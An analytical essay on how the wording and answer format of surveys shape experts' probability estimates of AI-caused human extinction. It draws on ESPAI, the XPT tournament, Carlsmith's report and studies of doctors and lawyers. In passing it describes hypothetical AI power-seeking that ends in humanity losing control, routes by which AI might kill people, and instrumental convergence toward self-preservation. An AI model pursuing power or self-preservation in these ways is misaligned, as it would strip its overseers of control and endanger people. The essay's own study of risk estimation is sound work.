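The fullest published breakdown is for the question in which people divided 100% among five outcomes of advanced AI. The table shows the percentages they gave to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The figures come from Grace's summary of the 2022 survey, her later analysis of the same answers, and the 2023 results.

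| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents giving 0% | 25% | at most 36% |
| Respondents giving at least 5% | not reported | 57.8% |
| Respondents giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Respondents giving at least 25% | not reported | about 10% |
| Respondents giving at least 50% | 9% | not reported |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 14% | 9% |

In 2023, 64% of respondents gave both the best and the worst outcome a probability above zero, so at most 36% gave the worst outcome zero. Grace and colleagues don't report how many people answered exactly 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, although anyone could count them in the anonymized responses. Many answers at 50%, with few at 40% or 60%, would suggest that some people used 50% to mean "I don't know".

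In 2022, a quarter of the researchers answered zero and nearly half answered 10% or more. Only 27% answered anything in between, and the median answer, 5%, fell in that range.

Many of those zeros may be small probabilities that people rounded down, since it is easier to make five numbers add up to 100 without decimals. This rounding doesn't change the median of 5%, because an unrounded answer of 0.1%, or even 2%, would still be below it.

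The share of researchers giving at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Fifty-fifty answers alone would not easily explain this rise, since the question hadn't changed. Some researchers had probably become more worried, though the two surveys also reached different people.

### When the middle option is "a coin flip"

Written-out options removed the blip at 50% in Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin's studies, but a badly chosen set of options can give undecided people another default answer. The Harvard audience poll offered seven ranges, each with a label in words: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. The middle range, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip" and contained the audience's median before the event.

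*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 57% chose a range at or above 40%, and the mean was 50.5%. If everyone had picked a range at random, the median and the 57% share would have been the same, and the mean would have been 50%, counting each range as its midpoint. On these figures alone, the audience's answers look like random guesses.

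Individual answers show that people weren't just guessing. After the event, 61% chose the same range as before, while random picking would have produced a match 14% of the time. They may have remembered their first answer, since the event lasted about an hour. But most of those who changed their minds moved up, which guessing wouldn't explain. The audience may have been divided between confident optimists and confident pessimists, or mostly unsure. Only 17% were "very" or "completely" confident beforehand. Comparing confidence across the ranges would show whether the people who chose "a coin flip" were the least sure.

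None of this explains why the audience's median was so much higher than the 5% that AI researchers had given. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, since people had come to hear Nate Soares, president of MIRI, speak about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (Soares also co-wrote the paper, with the moderator.) Before he spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls with the same wording. That question had no probability ranges and no extra condition, so neither could have caused the difference, though advances in AI since the earlier polls may explain some of it.

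The condition about "unimpeded" development could raise an estimate, but it's unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Someone who answers 50% with that condition and 5% without it must think there is at most a 10% chance that development will stay unimpeded, because at any higher chance the unimpeded cases alone would push the unconditional answer above 5%.

The ranges lost detail at the low end. Someone who believed 4% and someone who believed one in a million both had to choose "under 5%", and a person who believed exactly 5% would count as 12.5%, the midpoint of the next range. But that person would have to skip both "unlikely" and "possible but unlikely" to reach "a coin flip". The layout may have drawn some people towards the middle, but it's hard to believe it moved half the audience that far.

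The poll also provides little evidence about experts. Only eight of the 89 respondents were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject, and ten described their familiarity with arguments about AI risk as "expert level".

### Zeros, tiny numbers and three kinds of average

XPT participants were much less likely than ESPAI respondents to answer zero. Of 163 forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100, seven were exactly zero, and superforecasters gave six of them. Superforecasters made up about half the participants, but they also gave all five zeros for extinction from any cause and eight of the ten for extinction from nuclear war.

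The lowest forecast above zero was 1 in 100 billion. Some who answered zero may have thought extinction impossible within the period, while others may have seen no point in choosing between a billionth and a trillionth. Superforecasters who answered zero probably didn't do so because they had trouble with decimals.

Excluding zeros, the middle 90% of forecasts for human extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, a nearly 400,000-fold range. The choice of average therefore matters a great deal.

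Suppose 95 people in a survey answer 5% and five others answer 50% because they have no idea. The mean is (95 × 5 + 5 × 50) ÷ 100, or 7.25%. The median is still 5%. A *geometric mean*, which multiplies the 100 answers together and takes the hundredth root, gives about 5.6%. The table adds two variations.

| Answers from 100 people | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 say 5%, five say 50% | 7.25% | 5% | 5.6% |
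| 95 say 0.1%, five say 50% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| 94 say 5%, five say 50%, one says 0% | 7.2% | 5% | 0% |

The mean depends on the size of every answer, so a few large ones can outweigh many small ones. If 5% of people write 50%, the mean is at least 2.5%, even if everyone else says one in a billion. The median is the middle answer, so an answer of 50% affects it no more than an answer of 6% would, provided both are above the median.

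The geometric mean depends on ratios, so an answer ten times the typical figure raises it by the same factor as an answer one tenth of that figure lowers it. This suits probabilities that differ by factors of thousands, but it fails when anyone answers zero. The calculation multiplies all the answers together, so a single zero makes the result zero, even if 99 other people gave higher answers.

Analysts therefore have to drop the zeros or replace them. Dropping them excludes the most sceptical forecasters. Replacing them means picking a number without knowing whether those forecasters would have accepted it. Replacing the XPT's seven zeros with one in a million would lower the geometric mean for AI extinction by about 30%, while replacing them with one in a quadrillion would lower it by about 70%.

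Even without the zeros, the averages differ widely. If we convert each XPT forecast of AI extinction into a constant annual risk, the mean is 0.12%, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. The mean is about 22 times the geometric mean, and the highest forecast accounts for roughly a sixth of the mean.

### How much can fifty-fifty answers explain?

Non-literal answers can explain very little of the experts' medians. On ESPAI's five-outcome question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, and about 10% gave at least 25%. If we discarded every answer of 25% or more as meaningless, about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median would not fall below 5%. If we instead replaced those high answers with what the respondents really believed, the median would fall below 5% only if more than about three quarters of them believed the risk was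 under 5%. "Fifty-fifty" is also a less natural reply when there are five outcomes to fill in.

Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" could distort the results of ESPAI's direct question about extinction more, because it asked for a single probability. If a tenth of those who answered the general version in 2023 had written 50% for this reason, leaving them out would lower the mean from 16.2% to 12.4%. The median would probably stay at 5%, because it would only move from the middle of the original answers, ranked from lowest to highest, to a point 45% of the way up. About 42% of answers to the five-outcome question were below 5%, and answers to the direct question tended to be higher.

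Fifty-fifty answers could therefore explain a noticeable part of the mean, but probably not the whole gap between 16.2% and 5%. To explain all of it, about a quarter of respondents would need to have meant "I don't know" by 50%, and the published quartiles show that no more than about a quarter can have answered 50% or higher. Nearly everyone with a high estimate would then have to be expressing ignorance, including the researchers who have argued for years that the danger is real.

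In the XPT, at most about eight people could have put the risk of human extinction from AI at 50% or more, since 95% of the forecasts above zero were no higher than 37%. Eight answers are too few to matter for the median of all participants. They could matter for the median of the 29 AI experts if most of the eight were in that group, but people who had spent months defending their forecasts in writing seem unlikely to have used 50% to mean "I don't know".

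ESPAI could ask everyone who gives a probability of extinction whether the number is a good estimate or they don't know, using a follow-up question like the one Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked in 2012. The answers would make most of these calculations unnecessary, and would also show how many of the researchers who wrote 5% were no surer of their number than those who wrote 50%.

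## Does listing causes, outcomes or steps change experts' estimates?

A question about extinction risk can ask for one overall probability or divide the risk into causes, outcomes or steps. ESPAI has asked about extinction as a single event and as one of five possible outcomes of advanced AI. The XPT asked for the total risk and for the risk from each of several causes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe into six steps and gave each step a probability. These choices would hardly matter if experts followed the rules of probability exactly, because the risks from separate causes would add up to roughly the total and the probabilities of the steps would multiply to it. But doctors and lawyers don't follow those rules very closely, even in their own professions.

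### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the description of an event and not the event itself. Each description has some amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and its judged probability is its share of the total. For a description A and its alternative B, with support *s*(A) and *s*(B):

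P(A) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose that for some researcher, "AI causes human extinction by 2100" has a support of 1 and "AI does not cause human extinction by 2100" has a support of 19. The researcher will answer 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If the question adds that AI could do this by escaping human control, by helping terrorists design a virus, by starting a nuclear war or in some other way, the event is the same, but the list might raise its support to 1.8. The answer would then be 1.8/(1.8 + 19), or 8.7%. If the survey asked about each route separately and added up the answers, the theory predicts a total of at least 8.7%.

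Listing the ways humanity might survive lowers the estimate of extinction risk. If such a list raised the support for survival from 19 to 30 while the support for extinction stayed at 1, the estimate would fall from 1/20, or 5%, to 1/31, or 3.2%.

Rose Hadshar, who summarized the XPT tournament's arguments about AI with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that teams listed nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as ways for AI to kill everyone. Teams also listed arguments against extinction, including that people would defend themselves and that AI would have little reason to spend resources killing millions of people in very remote places. Under support theory, a forecaster's estimate could depend partly on which of these lists they recalled more easily.

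Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* that a list can work through memory, by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked, or through attention, by making a familiar possibility stand out. The difference matters for extinction estimates because listing engineered viruses makes an expert's answer better informed if the expert had forgotten about them, but not if the expert had already considered them and raises the estimate anyway.

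People might also take the question as a hint, since surveys don't usually ask about things that nobody thinks will happen. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking 196 Stanford undergraduates to write down the last digit of their phone number and then estimate the percentage of married couples in the United States with exactly that many children. Phone numbers are unrelated to family size, so the students had no reason to take the digit as a hint. The average estimates for the ten digits should have added up to no more than 100%, but they came to 199%.

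### Doctors, lawyers and political experts

Redelmeier's team gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also gave separate probabilities for appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

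The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%, counting the three extra diagnoses and whatever remained. They gave gastroenteritis 16% on average, compared with 31% in the short-list group. Doctors learn all three extra diagnoses at medical school, so they are unlikely to have learned anything from the long list.

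Going from 50% to 69% multiplies the odds by about 2.2. If a list of causes had the same effect on an AI researcher's odds of extinction, an answer of 5% would become about 10%, and an answer of 0.1% would become about 0.2%. An effect of that size is enough to account for the differences between ESPAI's questions, but it is far smaller than the drop in the public's estimates from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

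In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of just one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
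| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Only one of these outcomes can happen to the man, so the probabilities should total 100%. The 95% confidence interval for the physicians' total was 134% to 194%, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. Each group's average was also higher than the frequency reported in the medical literature. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so again they are unlikely to have taken the question as a hint.

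Extinction surveys often name one outcome and leave the respondent to imagine the others. But naming an outcome doesn't inflate its probability when there are only two possibilities. The distortion comes from dividing one of them into parts and leaving the other whole. When 149 medical students read about the same patient, half estimated the chance that he would survive his hospital stay and half the chance that he would die. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This suggests that asking AI researchers for the probability that humanity *survives* advanced AI would imply about the same extinction risk as asking about extinction directly.

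Listing more diagnoses also influenced decisions. The team described a woman with a fever, a headache and a long-standing immune disease to another 148 medical students. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it mentioned sinusitis and four more serious conditions, 32% did.

Lawyers estimate probabilities for clients deciding whether to settle, and eventually learn how their cases end. In *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, Fox and Birke (2002) ran six studies of attorneys, using injury claims, custody disputes and antitrust cases, and found strong evidence of bias in all six. The attorneys gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail, and when a case was broken into components, the probabilities generally added up to more than 100%. More detail about how a client might win also made the client more likely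 to turn down a settlement, while more detail about how the client might lose had the opposite effect.

Political experts are a closer match for people who study extinction, because they deal with large events that happen once. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked professional observers of world politics how easily history could have gone differently, for example during the Cuban missile crisis. Experts strongly committed to a general theory of politics tended to reject the idea that events it explained had nearly turned out differently. But when Tetlock and Lebow encouraged experts to think through particular alternatives, many found them more plausible than they had expected. The more effort they put into imagining other histories, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

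The experts' answers about the missile crisis are suspicious because their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%, which is impossible. We can see this problem even though nobody can rerun the crisis to find the true probabilities. Extinction estimates can be checked the same way if a survey asks about enough of the possibilities.

### An equal share for every outcome

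The number of outcomes listed can affect estimates even if the list doesn't remind anyone of an outcome they had overlooked. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) compared two questions about the next week's weather that mean the same thing. When people were asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day, which suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't), answers leaned towards one half. When the question was how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, answers leaned towards one seventh.

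*Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes how Ding and Feldman repeated this research with 603 people in the United States. They found the partition effect in most of the scenarios, but it was generally weaker than in the original, and two of the eleven effects they measured were indistinguishable from zero.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) suggested that people start by giving every listed event an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. In their five studies, people who knew more about a subject showed less of this bias. Leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible, although their work includes eliciting probabilities from other people.

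Knowing the subject seems to reduce the effect of listing causes, outcomes or steps, and being good with probabilities doesn't fully prevent it. It is unclear how much AI researchers' knowledge helps them. They know a great deal about how AI systems learn, but they are being asked what such systems will eventually do to humanity, which nobody has been able to observe.

A simple formula shows how strong the effect could be. Let *b* be what a person really believes, *n* the number of outcomes listed and *w* the weight the person gives to an equal split. The answer *p* is then:

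*p* = *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*b*

Suppose someone believes the risk of extinction is 1% and gives the equal split a weight of 0.2. The table shows how they would answer three versions of the question.

| Outcomes listed | From the equal split | From the belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two: extinction or no extinction | 10% | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| Five: extinction is one of them | 4% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Seven: three are different kinds of extinction | 8.6% | 0.8% | 9.4% |

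Most of each answer comes from the layout of the question. If this person believed the risk was one in a million, their answer to the two-outcome version would still be 10%. A modest pull towards equal shares can therefore raise a very small probability by a factor of thousands. Unpacking on the scale seen among the Stanford doctors could not do that. The formula also shows that adding outcomes doesn't always lower the estimate for extinction, because the effect depends on whether the survey adds harmless futures or new causes of extinction.

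### Five futures for advanced AI

ESPAI's five-outcome question has researchers assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These range from "extremely good" (for example, a rapid rise in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The three in between are good on balance, roughly neutral and bad on balance. An equal split would give each outcome 20%.

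Grace reports that the averages in 2022, from the best outcome to the worst, were 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%. All are within about six points of 20%, as they would be if many researchers had started from an equal split. But averages can be close to equal even when individual answers aren't. If half the researchers were certain of a wonderful future and half were certain of a terrible one, each of those outcomes would average 50%, although nobody had answered 50%. The medians for the two extremes were further from 20%, at 10% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad.

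A better test compares the five-outcome question with the direct questions about extinction, which have only two possible outcomes. Nearly all respondents in 2023 answered both kinds of question. Grace and colleagues report a mean of 9% for "extremely bad", while the means for the direct questions ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%.

A partition effect would produce that difference. The content of the questions should have produced the opposite one, because the assumption that these machines will exist and the looser label "extremely bad" should both have raised the five-outcome answers.

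The formula gives an estimate of the weight *w* from the gap between the answers. If researchers hold the same belief each time, their answers to a two-outcome and a five-outcome question should differ by *w*/2 − *w*/5, or 0.3*w*. The means for 2023 were 16.2% on the general direct question and 9% on the five-outcome one, which gives a weight of 0.24 and an underlying belief of about 5.5%. But the means for 2022 were 15.7% and 14%, which gives a weight of only 0.06 and a belief of 13.6%. The medians were 5% on both questions in both years, which gives a weight of zero.

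These results are too inconsistent to be treated as measurements. The wording was the same in both years, so a stable habit of splitting probability equally should have produced similar weights. The calculation does show that a partition effect of plausible size could explain the whole gap between the 2023 means. If so, researchers' average belief could be well below both averages AI Impacts published.

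Individual answers show that not everyone was pulled that strongly toward an equal split. Someone who gives the equal split (20% per outcome) a weight of 0.2 would answer at least 4% on the five-outcome question, however small they think the risk is. In 2022, a quarter of the researchers answered zero. Grace and colleagues also mention a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers that used the same five labels, in which the median answer for "extremely bad" was 2%. A researcher who gave that answer can't have given the equal split a weight of more than 0.1.

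If there is a partition effect in ESPAI, it is probably strong for some respondents and absent for others. Suppose one researcher in five has no idea and splits the probability equally among the outcomes, while the rest answer 1%. The mean will be 10.8% with two outcomes and 4.8% with five, as in the table, but the median will be 1% both times. On the direct questions, an equal split is the same as the fifty-fifty answer.

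Unpacking is another possible explanation for the lower mean. The five-outcome question describes three futures in which AI does no harm overall, and reading about them may make a good outcome seem more likely. AI Impacts could separate the two explanations by adding examples without adding outcomes. One randomly assigned group would see the usual label, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and another would see "extremely bad" followed by several different disasters. If the second group gave that outcome a higher probability, the examples would be the cause, because both groups would have five outcomes to fill in. A third group could see each disaster as a separate outcome, and any further rise in the total would come from the extra answer boxes.

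### Do the causes of extinction add up?

The XPT had a separate question on the total risk of extinction, so it should be possible to check whether the estimates for individual causes add up to more than the total. The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk by 2100 from Hadshar's summary, along with their medians for catastrophe.

| Cause | Extinction | Catastrophe |
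|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Causes that don't involve humans | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| Sum of the causes | 0.47% | 7.98% |
| Median answer for the total | 1% | 9.05% |

Support theory predicts that listing causes inflates estimates, so the superforecasters' estimates for the separate causes should add up to more than their estimate of the total risk. For extinction, they add up to less than half of it. The gap is even wider for 2050, when the medians for AI, nuclear weapons and causes that don't involve humans add up to 0.041% and the total is 0.3%. That sum leaves out pathogens, but including them wouldn't close the gap, because superforecasters put the risk from pathogens at only about 0.012% for the whole period to 2100.

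This can happen even when each forecaster's own numbers add up, because the medians for separate causes don't have to sum to the median total. Suppose one forecaster sees a 3% risk from AI alone, another sees a 3% risk from nuclear war alone, and a third sees a 3% risk from pathogens alone. Each gives a total of 3%, so the median total is 3%. But for each cause, two of the three forecasters say zero, so the median for every cause is zero and the medians sum to zero.

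The total also covers causes not listed in the table, such as a technology nobody has invented yet. But to account for the whole gap, those causes would have to get about 0.53% from superforecasters, more than AI and everything else in the table combined. That would be surprising, since nobody thought these dangers were worth a separate question.

Some of the gap between the total and the sum of the causes may arise because forecasters choose a round number for the total. A forecaster whose causes add up to 0.5% may write 1% without doing the sum, because it seems suitably small. For catastrophe, where the estimates are large enough for whole percentages to work fairly well, the causes add up to almost nine tenths of the total. This fits with people losing track of the arithmetic at very small probabilities, but differences in how much forecasters disagreed about each cause could produce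 the same pattern.

The pathogen figures are also not quite comparable with the others. The tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the organisers left questions about engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament and asked most participants about them in a single survey afterwards.

The experts' totals are even harder to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 6% among domain experts for extinction from all causes, but the 3% for AI comes from AI specialists, and specialists in other fields supplied the medians for their own subjects. Adding these medians would combine estimates from different people, each of whom may have chosen a field because it seemed dangerous.

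The medians therefore don't show whether there was an unpacking effect in the XPT. Each participant's own forecasts would be much more informative. Someone who gives 3% to AI and 1% to nuclear war should give a total of about 4% or more, and anyone whose causes add up to far more than their total has contradicted themselves. This check could still miss an effect, because months of discussing individual causes may also raise people's estimates of the total. To detect that, the organisers would need a separate group to estimate the total without hearing about any particular cause.

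### When more steps mean a lower answer

A survey can also divide extinction into steps that must all happen. The best-known example is Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which concerns highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith estimated the chance of each step happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

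| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends with humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 5.4% |
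| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Only two of the six probabilities are below one half, but multiplying all six gives about 5%. If Carlsmith had made each of the first five ten percentage points higher, the result would have been 12%. If he had made each ten points lower, it would have been 1.8%. That is a nearly sevenfold range, from differences too small for most people to judge. Few could say whether their confidence in a claim like "safe versions are much harder to build" is 40% or 50%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

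Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argues that this kind of calculation tends to make events look less likely than they are, and calls the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage about an even chance, which produced an overall probability of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

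One successful long shot is weak evidence of an error, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting an error are more persuasive than the example. People are reluctant to call any step 95% or 99% certain, and this lowers the result further with each step added. They also find it hard to judge a step as if the earlier ones had already happened. A candidate who has survived three stages that were expected to end the campaign is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the estimated chance of surviving the fourth should rise. Finally, a list of steps covers only one route to an event that might come about in other ways.

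Carlsmith's method addresses part of this problem in principle, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have occurred. But someone who has just given a step a 40% chance may still treat it as uncertain when estimating the later ones.

Support theory and the partition effect both suggest that splitting an argument into steps can lower an estimate. Each step is a point at which the disaster might not happen, so a question with six steps gives the respondent six reasons to expect survival. A person with no idea what to say might answer 50% to a direct question. If the same person answers 50% to each of six steps, the answers multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. With ten steps, the result would be about 1 in 1,000, even though the person knows no more about the risk.

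Splitting a question into steps can also raise an estimate. Suppose that at each of six steps, someone's answer is a weighted average of their real belief, with a weight of 0.8, and 50%, with a weight of 0.2. If they believe each step is 90% likely, they will answer 82% each time, and the product will fall from 53% to 30%. If they believe each step is 10% likely, they will answer 18%, and the product will rise from 1 in a million to about 34 in a million. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies most strongly to people who think catastrophe is the likely result. For a sceptic who doubts every step, dividing the question up could make the estimate too high.

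People who estimate the final result directly can go wrong as well. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, studied how doctors judge an outcome that depends on a sequence of events. According to Discover, 215 physicians in a study of this kind estimated the probability of two events together and then of each one separately, and they tended to overestimate the combination. Estimating each step would reveal whether someone had committed the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. So when an expert's direct estimate is higher than the product of their step estimates, either the direct estimate or the step estimates could be wrong.

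The XPT came close to asking for extinction in two steps. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the risk of extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares their answers with the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction caused by AI:

| Median for extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
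|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The overall risk must be at least the chance that such AI arrives multiplied by the risk if it does. Taken at face value, the superforecasters' medians therefore imply at most a 22.5% chance that it arrives by 2070, and the experts' medians imply at most a one-in-three chance. A forecaster who gave either group's median answers and also thought such AI would probably arrive by 2070 would be inconsistent, but medians alone can't show that anyone was.

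The wording makes even this comparison doubtful. The tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction, but the later survey asked only for "the probability of human extinction", without naming a cause. A forecaster who took this literally would have included nuclear war, pathogens and every other cause. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had put extinction from all causes at 1%, and the median domain expert had put it at 6%, with no assumption about AI. Both groups gave the same figures in the later survey. The apparent fourfold rise among superforecasters may therefore reflect how much more dangerous they think artificial general intelligence would make the world, or it may have appeared because the later question didn't name AI as the cause.

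## Do forecasting skill, prior thought and debate protect against these effects?

Superforecasters and AI risk specialists have advantages over ordinary survey respondents that should make their estimates less sensitive to question wording and answer format. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, many specialists formed a view long before they were surveyed, and XPT participants spent months debating their estimates.

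### What superforecasters have shown they can do

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers competed in forecasting tournaments for a US intelligence research agency. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (better) than its rivals' over four years and more than 400 questions. One rival was a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

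Superforecasters give more precise probabilities than other people, and the extra precision makes their forecasts more accurate. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that when Mellers rounded the project's forecasts to the nearest five percentage points, superforecasters became less accurate, whereas ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy even when she rounded to the nearest 20. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues also found that sorting the project's forecasts into seven broad categories made them less accurate. So a superforecaster who writes 0.4% is less likely than most people to have simply rounded to a convenient number.

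Superforecasters pay more attention than ordinary forecasters to the length of the forecast period. Tetlock and Gardner report that ordinary forecasters gave Syria's Assad regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

If an event has the same probability *f* in every period, its probability over *T* periods is:

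1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

By this formula, a 15% chance over three months becomes 28% over six, close to the superforecasters' 24%. A 40% chance becomes 64%, but the ordinary forecasters barely raised their estimate. Such errors can be much larger over a century. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which compounds to 63% over 100 years. Someone who averages the yearly risks will say 1%, and someone who adds them up will say 100%.

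Handling time correctly doesn't fix a bad first number, though. Tetlock and Karvetski's team suggest that people start from a sense of how strongly conditions favour an outcome, convert that into a probability for the first period, and stay anchored to it. Suppose the form leads a forecaster to write 0.1% for the next five years, when 0.01% would have expressed the same belief equally well. Compounded correctly over 78 years, the first figure gives about 1.5% and the second about 0.16%, so a roughly tenfold difference remains.

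### Few questions about very unlikely events

The agency wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones. Almost everyone would have been right about whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day, so its question writers chose events they judged 10% to 90% likely, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013 or casualties in a naval clash in the South China Sea. Forecasts on such questions can still drop below 1% as the deadline approaches, but by then the forecaster mainly has to notice how little time is left.

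The statistician Nassim Taleb and colleagues accuse the superforecasting programme of pretending to measure extreme risks through "sports-like tournaments". Tetlock and colleagues reply that measuring such risks was never the goal, but they concede that nobody has tested whether their ways of selecting and training forecasters work for them. They also concede that there are statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

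Their own rough figures help to show why. When superforecasters set their threshold for a warning so that they catch half of the events that happen, they also give false warnings for 16% of the events that don't. Ordinary forecasters who catch half give false warnings for 31%. If half of all the events happen, about 76% of the superforecasters' warnings are right, compared with 62% of the others'. If only 1 event in 1,000 happens, and both groups are still as good at telling which events will happen, those shares fall to 0.31% and 0.16%. The superforecasters' warnings are still about twice as likely to be right. But to turn one of their warnings into a probability, we have to know whether the starting rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and we have no record of human extinctions from which to estimate it.

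A forecaster can also have this kind of skill and still give probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. If an answer format made someone multiply every small probability by ten, they would still distinguish the more likely events from the less likely ones just as well, but each of those estimates would be wrong by a factor of ten. The Brier score does depend on how high the probabilities are, but it barely penalizes such errors when the probabilities are tiny.

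Knowledge of a subject can improve forecasts that look decades ahead. Tetlock and Karvetski's team scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or have their borders change over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. But the team again left out the rarest events, this time those with a base rate below 5% over 25 years. It also lists a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among the study's weaknesses.

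In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on that measure, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, about a quarter of the 0.38% for superforecasters overall. We'd expect this if the percent scale inflates small probabilities and better forecasters resist that effect. But sceptics may have found it easier to predict the forecasts of a mostly sceptical group. Even if skill explains the whole difference, a fourfold reduction is much smaller than the public's drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

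### Researchers who had thought about it before

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked all respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought about this "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought about it "little" or "very little".

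The difference may be smaller than it looks, because AI researchers favour round numbers and a modest change in the share answering 10% or more can move the median from 5% to nearly 10%. The paper's figures for the five-outcome question can't be used to check this, because they contradict each other. In one table, 71% of the researchers who had thought more gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10%. In another, the same group's median is 5%, but it would have to be above 10% if the first figure were right.

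Grace and colleagues also warn that thinking may not be the cause, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to think about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found a similar pattern, in which the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Respondents rated their agreement with statements instead of giving probabilities, so the percent scale can't have produced the link between familiarity and concern. But the direction of cause is unclear here too, because about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, who presumably knew the ideas because they had chosen to work on the risk.

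Members of the public gave far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might happen to AI researchers "at some scale". But they argue that examples of other risks are unlikely to lower the researchers' estimates radically, because people who had thought more about the topic gave higher numbers.

The argument weakens one explanation of the 5% median, that researchers wrote the first number that came to mind and would have written a far smaller one after a little reflection. It is only weak evidence about the effect of the answer format, because everyone in the comparison answered in percentages. A person could think about AI for years and become more worried without learning how a 5% risk differs from a 0.05% one.

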